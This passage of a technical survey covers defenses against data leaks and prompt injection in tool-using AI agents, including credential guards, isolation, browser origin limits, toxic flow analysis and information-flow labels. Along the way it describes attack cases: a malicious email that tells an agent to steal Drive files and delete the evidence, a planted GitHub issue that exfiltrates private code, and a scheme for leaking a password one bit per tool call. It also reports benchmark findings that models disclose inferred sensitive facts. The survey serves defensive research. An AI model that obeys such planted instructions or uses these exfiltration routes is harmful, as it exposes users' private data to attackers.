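An instruction works only if the model follows it, so the researchers also tried a guard made of ordinary code. The guard tracks credentials the agent has read and blocks tool calls that would write them somewhere else. They tested it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using only the browser pathway, with 39 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair used the same prompt, one with the guard on and one with it off.

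The guard blocked 49 attempted writes. The share of runs in which a credential reached a writing tool fell from 79.5% to 51.3%. Because there were so few runs, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 49 percentage points. Task completion was 76.9% without the guard and 79.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

About half the guarded runs still leaked, probably because the guard did not track every source. In a larger comparison on the same model, credentials also entered through the web fetcher, whose results the guard did not track, and all the remaining leaks were on the browser pathway. Across all nine pathways, leakage in that comparison fell from 40.1% to 4.7%. But the researchers had collected the unguarded runs three months earlier, and most of the prompts were worded differently, so the guard may not account for the whole drop.

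An earlier version of *MCPHunt* said that a guard eliminated unsafe writes for four of the five models. The researchers have withdrawn that claim because they found no data or code that reproduces it.

### Secrets that no single source contains

A guard of this kind looks for a string that exists in a source, but an agent can also disclose a secret that appears in none of its sources. A calendar might show weekly appointments at a street address, and a map service might list a cancer clinic there. Neither record identifies the person as a patient, but an agent could reveal this by combining them in an expense report. The guard would have no secret string to match, because the agent inferred the secret instead of copying it.

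Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, define the risk by comparing the conclusion with its parts. If s measures sensitivity, a leak of this kind occurs when

s(conclusion) − max s(single fragment) > δ,

where δ is a threshold for a significant increase. This makes the problem hard for access rules as well as for string matching. A rule that gives a combined text the strictest restriction on any of its sources would still let the conclusion through if every source is harmless on its own.

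The benchmark, TOP-Bench, contains 1,000 synthetic cases in its current revision. Each has an innocent request, six available tools and a sensitive conclusion that the request does not call for. No single tool's result supports the conclusion, but the combined results of the two to five tools needed for the task do. The model being tested chooses tools from their descriptions, receives those tools' stored results and writes an answer. A judge model decides whether the answer completes the task and whether it reveals the conclusion, and a second model reviews both decisions. People who checked a 30% sample agreed with the judge model about 90% of the time.

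In one case, the user asks whether an anonymized record and an identity check match. The record contains a coded marker, and the identity check includes a legend that links the marker to custody and court outcomes. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B chose the same tools and got the same results. GPT-5.4 answered that the two matched, but Qwen3-32B also explained what the marker meant, which disclosed the person's involvement with the justice system.

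GPT-5.4's restraint in that case was unusual. On average, the six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The disclosure rate ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It rose from 78.7% when the task needed two tools to 93.4% when it needed five. An agent with more connections may therefore reveal more, even if each service holds only information that is harmless on its own.

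These rates are much higher than those in *MCPHunt*, but they do not mean that inference is the more common problem in practice. Qiao and colleagues built every case so that a sensitive conclusion was available, and they caution against reading the results as an estimate for deployed assistants. The benchmark also counts a leak when the conclusion appears in the answer, even if the answer goes only to the user who asked. Some of the conclusions are not very private, such as one about "packet addressing signals in a network communication trace", but these mild cases do not explain the average, since models leaked in 87.9% of the 59 cases that a model-assisted rating classed as critical.

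Instructions helped less here than they did with copied credentials. Without step-by-step reasoning, none of the three instructions tested brought the leak rate below 86%. Turning on reasoning in four of the models lowered their average leak rate from 89.4% to 81.4%. Adding an instruction to report only what the task needed lowered it to 69.8%, while completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. The paper's first version reported that a prompt cut leakage to 46.58%, but it used a different set of cases and models.

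In 11% of the runs with reasoning on, the model left the sensitive conclusion out of its answer but wrote it in its reasoning, where anyone with access to the agent's logs could still have read it. Qiao and colleagues also compared training with instructions on Qwen3-32B without reasoning. Training on examples of safe and unsafe answers lowered the model's leak rate on 500 separate cases from 78.4% to 64.8%, while the best instruction lowered it only to 74.0%.

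## Keeping services apart and closing the ways out

The simplest restrictions, which do not involve tracking data, are to keep certain services out of the same session, give each service its own context, limit which sites or accounts an agent may use, or close the channels through which data could leave. Ordinary code can enforce all four, so they still hold after a model has followed an injected instruction.

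Filters and training a model to resist attacks do not guarantee that an attack will fail. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a study in which attacks adapted to 12 published defenses got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

The drawback of the simple restrictions is that they apply to every request, so they also block legitimate work.

### Limiting what one session can combine

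Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the developer should start a new session with an empty context, or have a person or another reliable check approve what the agent does.

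Meta gives examples of what each pair rules out. A research assistant that browses the open web has A and C, so it runs in a browser without the user's logins. A malicious page can then steal little, but the assistant cannot read anything that requires the user's account. A coding agent that changes a company's production systems has B and C, so it receives only text from authors the company trusts. It cannot work from a stranger's bug report unless a person approves it first.

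An agent can also change pairs during a session. It might research a topic on the open web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This loss has to be permanent because any planted text stays in the context. For the same reason, the agent should also lose the ability to change those systems.

Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair as "safe". An agent with A and C can still do harm without access to private data, for example by deleting files. Part of the disagreement is about wording, because B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent without B should have nothing important to delete. Willison noted that Meta later changed the label to "lower risk".

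### Giving each service its own context

A host can also keep several services available but stop them from sharing a context. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) is a research prototype that works this way. Each app runs in a separate process with its own language model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, and a planner model in the hub chooses an app to handle it.

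Suppose the user asks to email a file from a cloud drive. The email app's model works out that it needs a file, and ordinary code reports this to the hub. The hub replies with the format the request must follow. If the user agrees, the hub delivers the request to the drive app, whose own model finds the file. The hub asks the user again before returning the file to the email app. Ordinary code discards any message in the wrong format.

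In one test, a malicious email contained instructions for the agent to steal documents from the user's Google Drive and delete the evidence. The attack worked on a comparison system where the apps shared a context, but in IsolateGPT the email app could not reach the drive without the user's consent. Isolation also stopped a ride-sharing app from raising a competitor's fares. The app's description contained an instruction to add $10 to those fares, but the competitor's model never received that description.

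Of 1,598 attacks, 20.2% succeeded against the comparison system. Against IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a permission request, and each request carried a warning. The test did not measure how often people approve a request despite the warning, so we don't know how many of those attacks would have succeeded. Both systems ran on GPT-4, so current models would probably give different rates.

Isolation did not reduce the share of tasks completed. On tasks that needed several apps to work together, the systems with and without isolation both gave the right final answer 95% of the time. IsolateGPT's performance overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of queries. But isolation gives the user more to do. When a user refused to share details from a medical booking with a flight-booking app, the flight booking came back incomplete and the user had to fill in the missing details by hand.

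Wu and colleagues did not try to prevent attacks within a single app, so a malicious email could still misuse the email app. They suggest that software could approve simple values such as dates, whole numbers and web addresses without asking the user. That seems unwise for web addresses, since a correctly formed address can still contain private data. The hub's planner relies on each app's description, which someone has to vet. *ACE* (2025), which proposes a later design, describes new attacks on systems that trust these descriptions or let the model choose the apps.

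### Limiting sites and accounts

Some boundaries run inside a service, so the host has to restrict which parts of it the agent can use. After demonstrating the GitHub theft, Invariant Labs proposed a rule that lets an agent access only one repository per session, according to a summary by BestHub. The rule stops an agent that has read a public issue from opening a private repository. It also prevents legitimate work across two repositories, such as updating a program and the library it depends on. If the one repository is private but accepts text from outsiders, that text can still influence what the agent does there.

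Google's Chrome browser applies a similar idea to websites. A user may be logged in to email, a bank and many other sites in the same browser. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's data, but an agent that can use every site could move data between them.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google limits which websites an agent can use. For each task, a gating function decides which origins (roughly, websites) are relevant. The agent can only read some of these, but can also click and type on others. If the user wants ingredients from a recipe site added to a cart at an online grocer, the agent needs to read the recipe site and type only at the grocer. The user's bank is not relevant to the task, so even a compromised agent could not open it. Chrome also hides embedded content, such as another company's advertisement, from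 the model if its origin is not on the list.

Web addresses need a separate check because they can carry data out. Chrome lets the agent open a model-written address only if that address is already known and public, so the agent presumably cannot open a private document through a link the model wrote, even when the user wants it to.

Parker acknowledges that agents have to work across sites, so data from any site the agent may read can still reach any site where it may type. A fake review on the grocer's site could also affect what the agent buys. When the agent proposes a new site, a separate model judges whether the site is relevant. Google keeps web content away from this model so that a page can't inject instructions into it directly. The model could still misjudge an unusual task and admit a site it should have refused, or refuse one the user needs.

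The first version, in December 2025, was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could act. By August 2026, Google had extended the agent to paying subscribers on Android in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). By October, subscribers in India could use it too (Kanchwala, 2026, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*). The agent still asks the user to approve some sensitive actions.

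### Closing the ways out

Willison observed in 2025 that vendors have usually fixed leaks by closing the one outbound channel an attack used. Microsoft did this with the ReLeak flaws.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, closes many channels through which data could leave. OpenAI launched it for enterprise and similar plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). When the setting is on, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off deep research (long automated web searches), agent mode and file downloads, and it limits images in answers. ChatGPT therefore cannot check today's train times or book a ticket.

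OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting does not cover. A prompt injection can still arrive in a saved page or an uploaded file and make the answer wrong. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps whatever network access it had.

Connected apps are probably the largest gap in Lockdown Mode. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to outside services and actions that change data in an app, where these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay on. OpenAI advises them against enabling untrusted apps, and against letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app if an attacker might see the result. It considers reading from trusted apps less risky, though these apps can supply the data an attacker wants. If a company lets ChatGPT send email to any address, data can leave that way even in Lockdown Mode.

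Code that blocks channels is reliable only for those its developers know about. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a way out that OpenAI had not intended. They used pop-up windows to extract a user's entire chat history despite Lockdown Mode. OpenAI had fixed the flaw on September 18, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

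### Finding dangerous combinations in advance

People who connect their own tools may not realize which combinations are dangerous. Invariant Labs (2025) introduced toxic flow analysis, which looks for these combinations before an attack happens.

The analysis starts with a graph of the sequences in which an agent could call its tools. It labels each tool by whether its results may contain untrusted text, whether it exposes private data and whether it can send data out. It then searches for sequences that include all three properties and scores how dangerous they are.

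The labels matter because they reduce the number of tool combinations to consider. An agent with *n* tools has 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is over a billion for 30 tools. If *u* tools bring in untrusted text, *p* expose private data and *s* can send data out, there are at most *u* × *p* × *s* ways to pick one tool for each role, or 60 with five, four and three tools.

Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* also defines a destructive flow, which needs only untrusted content and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. Willison thought the Rule of Two didn't cover this danger.

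Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* describes a development assistant that reads GitHub issues and project files. Its developers add a tool that can send web requests to any address, for integration tests. An attacker then files an issue claiming that a bug can be diagnosed only by sending the project's configuration files to an outside address. The analysis would find this path before anyone filed the issue. Removing the web request tool would close the path, but it would also stop the assistant from running the integration tests.

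Snyk points out that finding a flow does not block it, so someone still has to remove a tool or add a rule that stops the sequence when the agent tries to run it. Snyk sells such controls. Its current scanner, Snyk Agent Scan, reads the configuration files of agents such as Claude Code and Cursor and collects their tools' descriptions, so a server that gives false descriptions could mislead it. It also has to start local servers to get these descriptions, so scanning a hostile server can run the attacker's code. By default, the scanner asks for consent first.

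The consultancy Thoughtworks called toxic flow analysis a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), but still rated it "Assess", the rating for techniques worth exploring.

### An assistant with email, the web and a customer database

Suppose a company gives an employee's AI assistant full access to email, the live web and a customer database. Removing any one service still leaves the trifecta of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Email has all three parts by itself. If email is removed, the database still holds private data, and the web brings in untrusted text and can carry data out.

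The company can make the pairs safer by restricting what the assistant may do with each service. The table applies to a setup in which only the employee sees the assistant's answers, the app does not load links or images in them, and outsiders cannot write text into the database.

| Permitted actions | Missing part | Request that fails | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read saved web pages and the database | Way out | "Check where this customer's parcel is now" | A false page makes the answer wrong |
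| Read the database and send email | Untrusted text | "Answer the question this customer emailed" | The assistant sends one customer's data to another by mistake |
| Read email and the database | Way out | "Reply to everyone whose order is late" | A false email makes the answer wrong |
| Read email and saved web pages | Way out | "Register me for the event in this email" | A false email or page makes the answer wrong |
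| Use the live web and send email | Private data | "Email our ten largest customers about this recall" | A web page makes the assistant send spam in the employee's name |

If customers can write in a comments field in the database, the assistant that reads the database and sends email has all three parts again. The company would have to hide that field from the assistant or have someone approve each email.

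Some ordinary requests fail under every option. For example, an employee may want the assistant to read a complaint, look up the order, check the delivery company's website and reply. The employee could use separate sessions and copy the results between them, but would then be doing much of the assistant's work. If software copied the text automatically, it could include a planted instruction. Passing only an order number would be much safer, but would leave out the complaint itself.

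### When email supplies all three parts

Separating services does not protect a service that supplies all three parts by itself. Keeping email in its own context limits the damage to email, but a mailbox may hold password resets, contracts and medical letters.

The Rule of Two can still help because it limits how many abilities an agent has, rather than how many services it uses. Meta applies it to an inbox assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward private emails to an attacker. Limiting the assistant to any one of the three possible pairs of abilities stops the theft, but each pair does so in a different way.

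The assistant could process email only from trusted senders. It would then ignore new customers, and planted text could still arrive from a trusted sender's hijacked account or in a message a colleague forwards. Alternatively, it could work without access to sensitive data, but this suits a test environment better than a real inbox.

The third option is to let the assistant read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. This is probably the most practical choice for customer service, where the assistant has to read mail from strangers. It can still summarize the inbox and write to colleagues without approval, though an injection could make it send a colleague false information. Replies to customers need approval, and an employee who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them. Meta says the rule is also hard to apply to agents that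 run in the background, where asking a person to approve each action would be disruptive or ineffective.

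## Labelling data and checking the labels before each action

An assistant that answers a company's customers needs access to both email and customer records, but ordinary code can decide whether to allow each message based on where the data in it came from. The host labels every piece of data the agent reads, works out a label for whatever the model produces from that data, and compares labels before it runs a tool call.

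The method is much older than language models. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning pointed out that most access controls check who may open a file but not where its contents go afterwards. In a military system, a program allowed to read a top secret file and write to an unclassified one could copy the first into the second without breaking any access rule. Per-service permissions leave the same gap in an agent, because they don't control whether it copies data from one service to another.

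### Order and join

Denning's model sorts information into classes and defines which classes may flow into which. In the notation that agent researchers use, A ⊑ B means that information in class A may move to a place meant for class B. For example, unclassified ⊑ secret holds, but the reverse does not. The higher a class is in this order, the fewer places its information may go.

The model also needs a rule for combined data. A result computed from data in classes A and B belongs to their join, written A ⊔ B, which is the lowest class that both A and B may flow into. Denning derived this from what programs can do. A rule that let a program store a + b in a public variable but not a alone would contradict itself, because a + b equals a when b is zero. The join must therefore be at least as high as both A and B. It should also be no higher than that requires, because a program that may copy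 a and b separately into the same place can combine them there.

This is why labels cannot stop the inferences described earlier: a person who may read both sources may also read anything derived from them.

A set of classes with such an order and joins is a lattice, although strictly a lattice also has a greatest lower bound for every pair, which the agents discussed here do not need. The order is transitive, so if data may flow from class A to class B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. A sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation is secure, so a host can check one tool call at a time.

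### Labels for trust and for readers

Costa and colleagues use one lattice for integrity and another for confidentiality. The integrity lattice has two labels, with trusted ⊑ untrusted. Untrusted is the higher label because the agent may do less with untrusted data. The join of the two is untrusted, so a summary of twenty internal documents is untrusted if a stranger wrote even one sentence in them.

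The simplest confidentiality lattice has public ⊑ secret. A more useful one labels each piece of data with the set of people who may read it. The join is then the intersection of the sets, because only someone who may read both sources may read what the agent derives from them. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, the join is

{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}.

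A smaller reader set is a higher label because it allows fewer destinations. For reader sets S and R, S ⊑ R holds exactly when every member of R is also in S. Integrity labels can also be sets that list everyone who could have written the data, and their join is the union.

A full label has both parts, and each part joins separately. If the first document is trusted and the second is not, a summary of the two gets the label (untrusted, {Ben, Cara}).

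Someone has to assign the first labels. Costa and colleagues infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, though they acknowledge that people may have shared the email more widely. Mail servers can often authenticate a sender's address, which could justify trusting some messages more. A wrong label undermines every check that depends on it. If a company marks a shared folder as trusted and outsiders can add files to it, the policy engine will let their text direct the agent.

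### The tracked agent loop

Costa and colleagues added labels to the ordinary agent loop and built a system called FIDES on top of it. The basic version keeps one label for the whole context. At first, the context holds only the developer's instructions and the user's request, so its label is trusted and public. The program then repeats these steps:

1. A tool returns a result, and code attaches a label to the whole result or to individual fields in it.
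2. The program adds the result to the context and raises the context's label to the join of its old label and the result's label.
3. The model reads the context and requests a tool call. The choice of tool and every argument get the context's label.
4. The policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model, compares those labels with the rule for that tool.
5. If the call passes, the program runs it. The output gets the join of the labels on the request, on its arguments and on any stored data the tool may have read.

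The label in step 5 also goes on anything the tool writes. If the agent saves a summary of a stranger's email to a file, the file becomes untrusted, and opening it later makes the context untrusted again.

The model does not control any of this. An email forged to look as if it came from the chief executive may deceive the model, but it cannot change its own label. The program cannot tell which passages the model relied on, so in the third step it assumes, as a precaution, that the model relied on all of them.

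In the formal version of the loop, a failed check ends the run. In tests by Costa and colleagues, the program instead reported the block to the model, which could then try another approach. FIDES also hides some results from the model so that the context's label does not have to rise. A later section covers this technique.

### Two policies and how they combine

Costa and colleagues define two basic policies. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call them "trusted action" and "permitted flow":

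- **Trusted action:** the agent may make a consequential call, meaning one that changes something or sends data out, only from a trusted context.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only if every recipient may already read it. If the data's readers are S and the recipients are R, every member of R has to be in S.

Permitted flow limits what an attacker can learn, but on its own it does not stop prompt injection. An agent that has read a planted instruction could still delete files or send a colleague false information, as long as it revealed no data to anyone who didn't already have access to it.

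The trusted action policy alone does not stop leaks that happen without an attacker. A company would probably label its own team directory as trusted, so the policy would have allowed the agent in *MCPHunt* to copy API keys from the directory into the database.

A developer can require both policies or accept a call that meets either one. For a call that sends data, the results are:

| Context | Recipients may read the data | Trusted action only | Permitted flow only | Either | Both |
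|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | Run | Run | Run | Run |
| Trusted | No | Run | Block | Run | Block |
| Untrusted | Yes | Block | Run | Run | Block |
| Untrusted | No | Block | Block | Block | Block |

Costa and colleagues chose a rule for each tool. In their tests, deleting an email, sending money or changing a password required a trusted context. Sending an email or a chat message had to meet at least one of the two policies, and adding people to a calendar event had to meet both. Their version of permitted flow also rejected any message containing an untrusted link, because such a link could carry data out.

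Neither policy covered the agent's answer to the user. One attack in the tests only tried to make the agent praise a particular travel destination. FIDES doesn't prevent this, but the answer keeps its untrusted label, so an app could display a warning or withhold the text.

### Releasing data and trusting text on purpose

Users sometimes want an agent to share confidential data with someone new, such as an outside lawyer who needs a draft contract. Security researchers call this declassification. It is risky because an attacker may be able to trigger it.

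Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate the risk with a one-line program:

if x then y := declassify(z)

Here z is secret and y is public. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases anything, and an attacker who can change z controls what it releases. The declassification is robust if the attacker can change neither x nor z. An attacker who interferes with the program then learns no more than one who only watches it.

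Limiting how much the program releases is not enough on its own to protect the data. Suppose a shop's software may reveal any four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase. Someone who can choose which digits it reveals could collect the whole number over several purchases.

In an agent, x corresponds to the model's decision to send a message and z to the message's content. The "either" rule in the table provides robust declassification. It lets the agent send data to a new reader only when the context is trusted, meaning that no outsider's text could have influenced the decision or the content.

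Costa and colleagues say we can assume that a release of data is intentional if the agent's context is trusted. The *MCPHunt* results make that doubtful, because agents copied credentials that their tasks did not require. A trusted context rules out an outsider as the cause, but the user may still not have wanted the release.

Endorsement is the equivalent for integrity, in which a person or program decides to treat untrusted data as trusted. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each of which requires a consequential call. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. In the system that Kolluri and colleagues built, the user can instead endorse the email once, and the agent then completes the tasks without asking again. The user therefore has to notice any task an attacker has added before endorsing the email.

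Kolluri and colleagues decided not to offer the same shortcut for declassification. They ask the user to approve each call that would share private data, because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. For example, an employee may send a salary to the payroll provider but not to a client.

Endorsement does not always need a person. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a cryptographic signature on a software manual, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify a less restrictive label. Costa and colleagues mention endorsing a document after an injection classifier finds nothing wrong with it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantees. A signature is better evidence of who wrote a text, though it does not show that the text is correct.

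### A reply that would leak sales figures

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (2026) applies reader sets to an ordinary office task. Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who asks about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. No attacker is involved, but a helpful agent could use Priya's email to answer Marco's question.

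Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya}, and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. After the agent has read both, anything it writes has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

Marco is not in this set, so the agent is not allowed to send him a reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the email's readers would have been {Alex, Priya, Marco}. The intersection would then be {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could reply to Marco without asking.

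The same calculation also blocks harmless messages. Priya is not in {Alex} either, so the agent cannot thank her for the figures without approval. The result also depends on the order in which the agent works. If it had answered Marco before opening Priya's email, the label would still have been {Alex, Marco}, and the reply would have gone out. The reply could not have contained the figures, because the agent had not read them yet.

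Whether the check catches the leak also depends on the company's policy. Microsoft's sample policy for posting in a Teams channel enforces robust declassification. It allows any message from a trusted context. If the context is untrusted, it looks up the channel's members, allows the message if all of them may read it, and otherwise asks the user. If the company used this policy for email and labelled messages from colleagues as trusted, the context would still be trusted after the agent had read both emails, and the agent could send Marco the figures. To prevent this, the company would have to require permitted flow in trusted contexts as well, or at least require the user's approval before the agent shares anything with a new reader.

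### Labels that would stop the GitHub attack

In the attack by Invariant Labs, an issue in a public repository caused an agent to copy private information into a public pull request. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label data from public repositories as public and untrusted, and data from private repositories as private and trusted. With those labels, the attack would go as follows:

| Step | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
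|---|---|---|
| The user asks about open issues | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent reads the planted issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| The agent reads the private repositories | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| The agent requests a public pull request | Untrusted, private | The policy engine blocks the call |

The planted text could still deceive the model, and the agent could still read the private repositories, since reading them changes nothing and sends nothing out. The attack fails at the last step, the pull request, because it would show private data to the public. That violates permitted flow, and the data cannot be declassified because the context is untrusted.

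Limiting each session to one repository, as Invariant Labs proposed, would also have stopped the theft. Labels are less restrictive because an agent that reads only public repositories can still post publicly, and one that reads only private repositories can still work in them. But labels stop a developer's agent from fixing a public bug with help from private code, unless the developer approves the pull request.

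These two-part labels are also rather coarse. "Private" does not specify who may read the data, so an agent could copy one client's private code into another client's private repository without violating the policy. Reader sets would prevent this. Labelling private repositories as trusted also means trusting everyone who can write to them, including contractors and anyone who has taken over an employee's account.

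### What the checks leave out

Denning distinguished two ways information can move. In an explicit flow, a program copies a value or computes something from it. In an implicit flow, the value determines what the program does. Suppose b is 1 and a program runs the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". The program never copies a into b, but anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was zero.

The tracked loop is guaranteed to prevent only forbidden explicit flows. *Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) defined this guarantee precisely. Following data by its labels, generally called taint tracking, was already common in phone and web software, but researchers had not agreed on what it guaranteed.

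To apply the definition to an agent, take the tool calls from one run and treat them as a fixed script. Then imagine running that script on other data with the same public contents but different secrets. If the public results are always the same, the run satisfies explicit secrecy. In symbols, let g be the combined effect of the calls on stored data, and let d₁ ≈ d₂ mean that two data stores have the same public contents. For the store d₁ that the agent used, explicit secrecy requires that

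g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ ≈ d₂.

Because the script is fixed, the definition does not cover why the agent made those calls and not others. Suppose an agent reads a confidential test result and, only if it is positive, calls a clinic's tool for listing opening hours. The call has no arguments, so permitted flow has no data to check. Trusted action does not apply either, because looking up opening hours is not consequential. But the clinic's server receives the call, and someone who knows how the agent works could infer the result from it.

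An attacker could do this deliberately by planting an instruction to call one harmless-looking tool for each 0 bit in a password and another for each 1. At eight bits per character, an eight-character password would take 64 calls. This is slower and more conspicuous than emailing the password, which may be why Costa and colleagues consider explicit secrecy a practical compromise. Schoepe and colleagues note that ignoring implicit flows is riskiest when the attacker controls the program, and a successful injection gives an attacker some of that control.

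The guarantee also does not cover timing or the size of network messages. An observer might learn something from how long an agent takes to answer, even if every call passes its check. Costa and colleagues' formal argument also assumes the model is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, but deployed models usually involve some randomness.

Some implicit flows are easier to check if the agent has to write its whole plan before running any of it, as in the system presented in *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026). Code can inspect the plan's branches in advance, so the system can label an action according to the data that decides whether it happens, as well as the data it contains.

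### Why agents do not aim for full non-interference

Non-interference is the stronger property that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs by any route. It would rule out the clinic example, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for agents. In practice, once an agent had called any tool that might read a secret, it could no longer call any tool that might write somewhere public.

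Myers and colleagues make the same objection to non-interference in ordinary software, because most useful systems reveal some sensitive information in normal use. If an agent checks Alex's private calendar and tells a visitor that Tuesday is free, it has revealed something about the calendar. Non-interference forbids that reply even if Alex asked the agent to give it.

Language models make the property even harder to achieve. *GIF* (2026) points out that any token in a context may weakly affect any later one. An analysis that allows no influence therefore either rejects almost everything the model writes or takes too much computation. *GIF* instead proposes measuring how much information flows, so that a policy could ignore very small amounts.

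### Why a context's label only rises

A join is never lower than either of the labels it combines, and text usually stays in the context until the session ends. Without endorsement or declassification, a context's label can therefore rise but never fall. Denning described systems from the 1970s that worked the same way, including one called a "high water mark" mechanism. As a session goes on, the agent is allowed to do less without asking, which researchers now call label creep.

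Suppose that, for the customer support agent from the first section, each customer's record and tickets have two readers, the company's staff and that customer. The agent reads a ticket from customer A and looks up A's record, so its context has the readers {staff, A}. Under permitted flow, the agent can email A even though the ticket is untrusted, but it cannot send A's data to a stranger, which prevents the theft described in that section.

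Then the agent opens a ticket from customer B. The context's readers become {staff, A} ∩ {staff, B} = {staff}, so the agent can no longer email either customer without approval. It also needs approval to update any record, because the first ticket made the context untrusted. Starting a new session for each ticket solves both problems at a support desk, but it doesn't help with a task that needs both customers' data, such as checking whether they reported the same fault.

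An agent with a memory can and should carry restrictions from one session to the next. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that reads an invoice on Monday and saves the details. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice. If the memory stored the account number without its label, a number that an attacker had planted on Monday would look trusted on Tuesday. Their system saves each result with its label and restores the label when the agent uses the result again, so the agent still cannot pay the invoice on its own. Most invoices come from outside the company, so this restriction would also affect many legitimate payments. With strict checks on, their system completed 29.0% of AgentDojo tasks, down from 53.0%.

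Splitting a task among several agents, each with its own context and label, can slow the accumulation. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this without a language model. They generated random tasks in which some tool calls depended on the results of others, marked some calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. They compared several ways of connecting the agents against an ideal layout in which every agent could pass a result directly to the agent that needed it.

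Layouts that sent data through intermediaries did worse, because each intermediary took on the label of everything it passed along. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central coordinator added about five percentage points to the share of affected calls, and using a ring added about three. The gap between these layouts and the ideal one grew with the number of calls in a task.

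Using more agents reduced the spread of labels, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190.

Even the ideal layout could not keep sensitive labels from spreading, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems will also need safe ways to declassify data. Their measure probably overstates the loss in practice, because it counts every call made under a sensitive label, including calls that a policy would allow. The simulation used only two labels and no real workloads, so the percentages may not hold in actual offices.

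Both the simulation and the basic tracked loop assume that everything an agent has read affects everything it does next. The agent cannot send its thank-you note to Priya because Marco's email is in the context, even if the model did not use that email. A host that could tell which passages influenced the note could give it a lower label and let the agent send it.

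## Tracing influence through a language model

In ordinary software, a taint tracker can observe each operation, so it can pass a label along at every copy or calculation. It has no such operations to follow inside a language model, which may paraphrase a passage, summarize it, or use it only to decide what to do next. The model's output carries no record of where it came from, so the tracked agent loop labels everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in its context.

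Suppose that on Monday an agent reads a director's confidential memo about the Leeds office closing in March. The agent saves the note "northern site winding down in spring" to its memory. On Thursday, in a new session, the user asks it to answer a supplier's question about deliveries. The agent retrieves the note and tells the supplier to expect fewer orders after the first quarter.

Searching for exact copies, as *MCPHunt* did, would find nothing, because no phrase from the memo survives. Labelling the whole context would catch the leak if the memory kept the memo's label. But once the note was in the context, the agent would also need approval to send the supplier a harmless message about an invoice.

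Labelling each message by only the passages that influenced it would avoid this, but wrongly judging that a passage had no influence would remove a label that should have stayed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Sightline* how often the cautious rule is wrong for single model calls in open-source programs. Only 12–14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so the rule was usually right. An agent's context is often much longer than one prompt, so it may contain a higher share of unused text.

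Asking the model to cite its sources would not be enough to trace what influenced its output. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from whatever influenced it. For example, a false note in memory can cause an action without supporting it.

### Regenerating an answer from fewer inputs

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues proposed a direct test in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024). The system generates an answer from all the inputs, then generates more answers from smaller sets of them. If a smaller set produces a similar answer, the answer needs only that set's labels. For example, if an agent has read a public price list and the Leeds memo, but gives the same reply about prices from the price list alone, the reply can be public.

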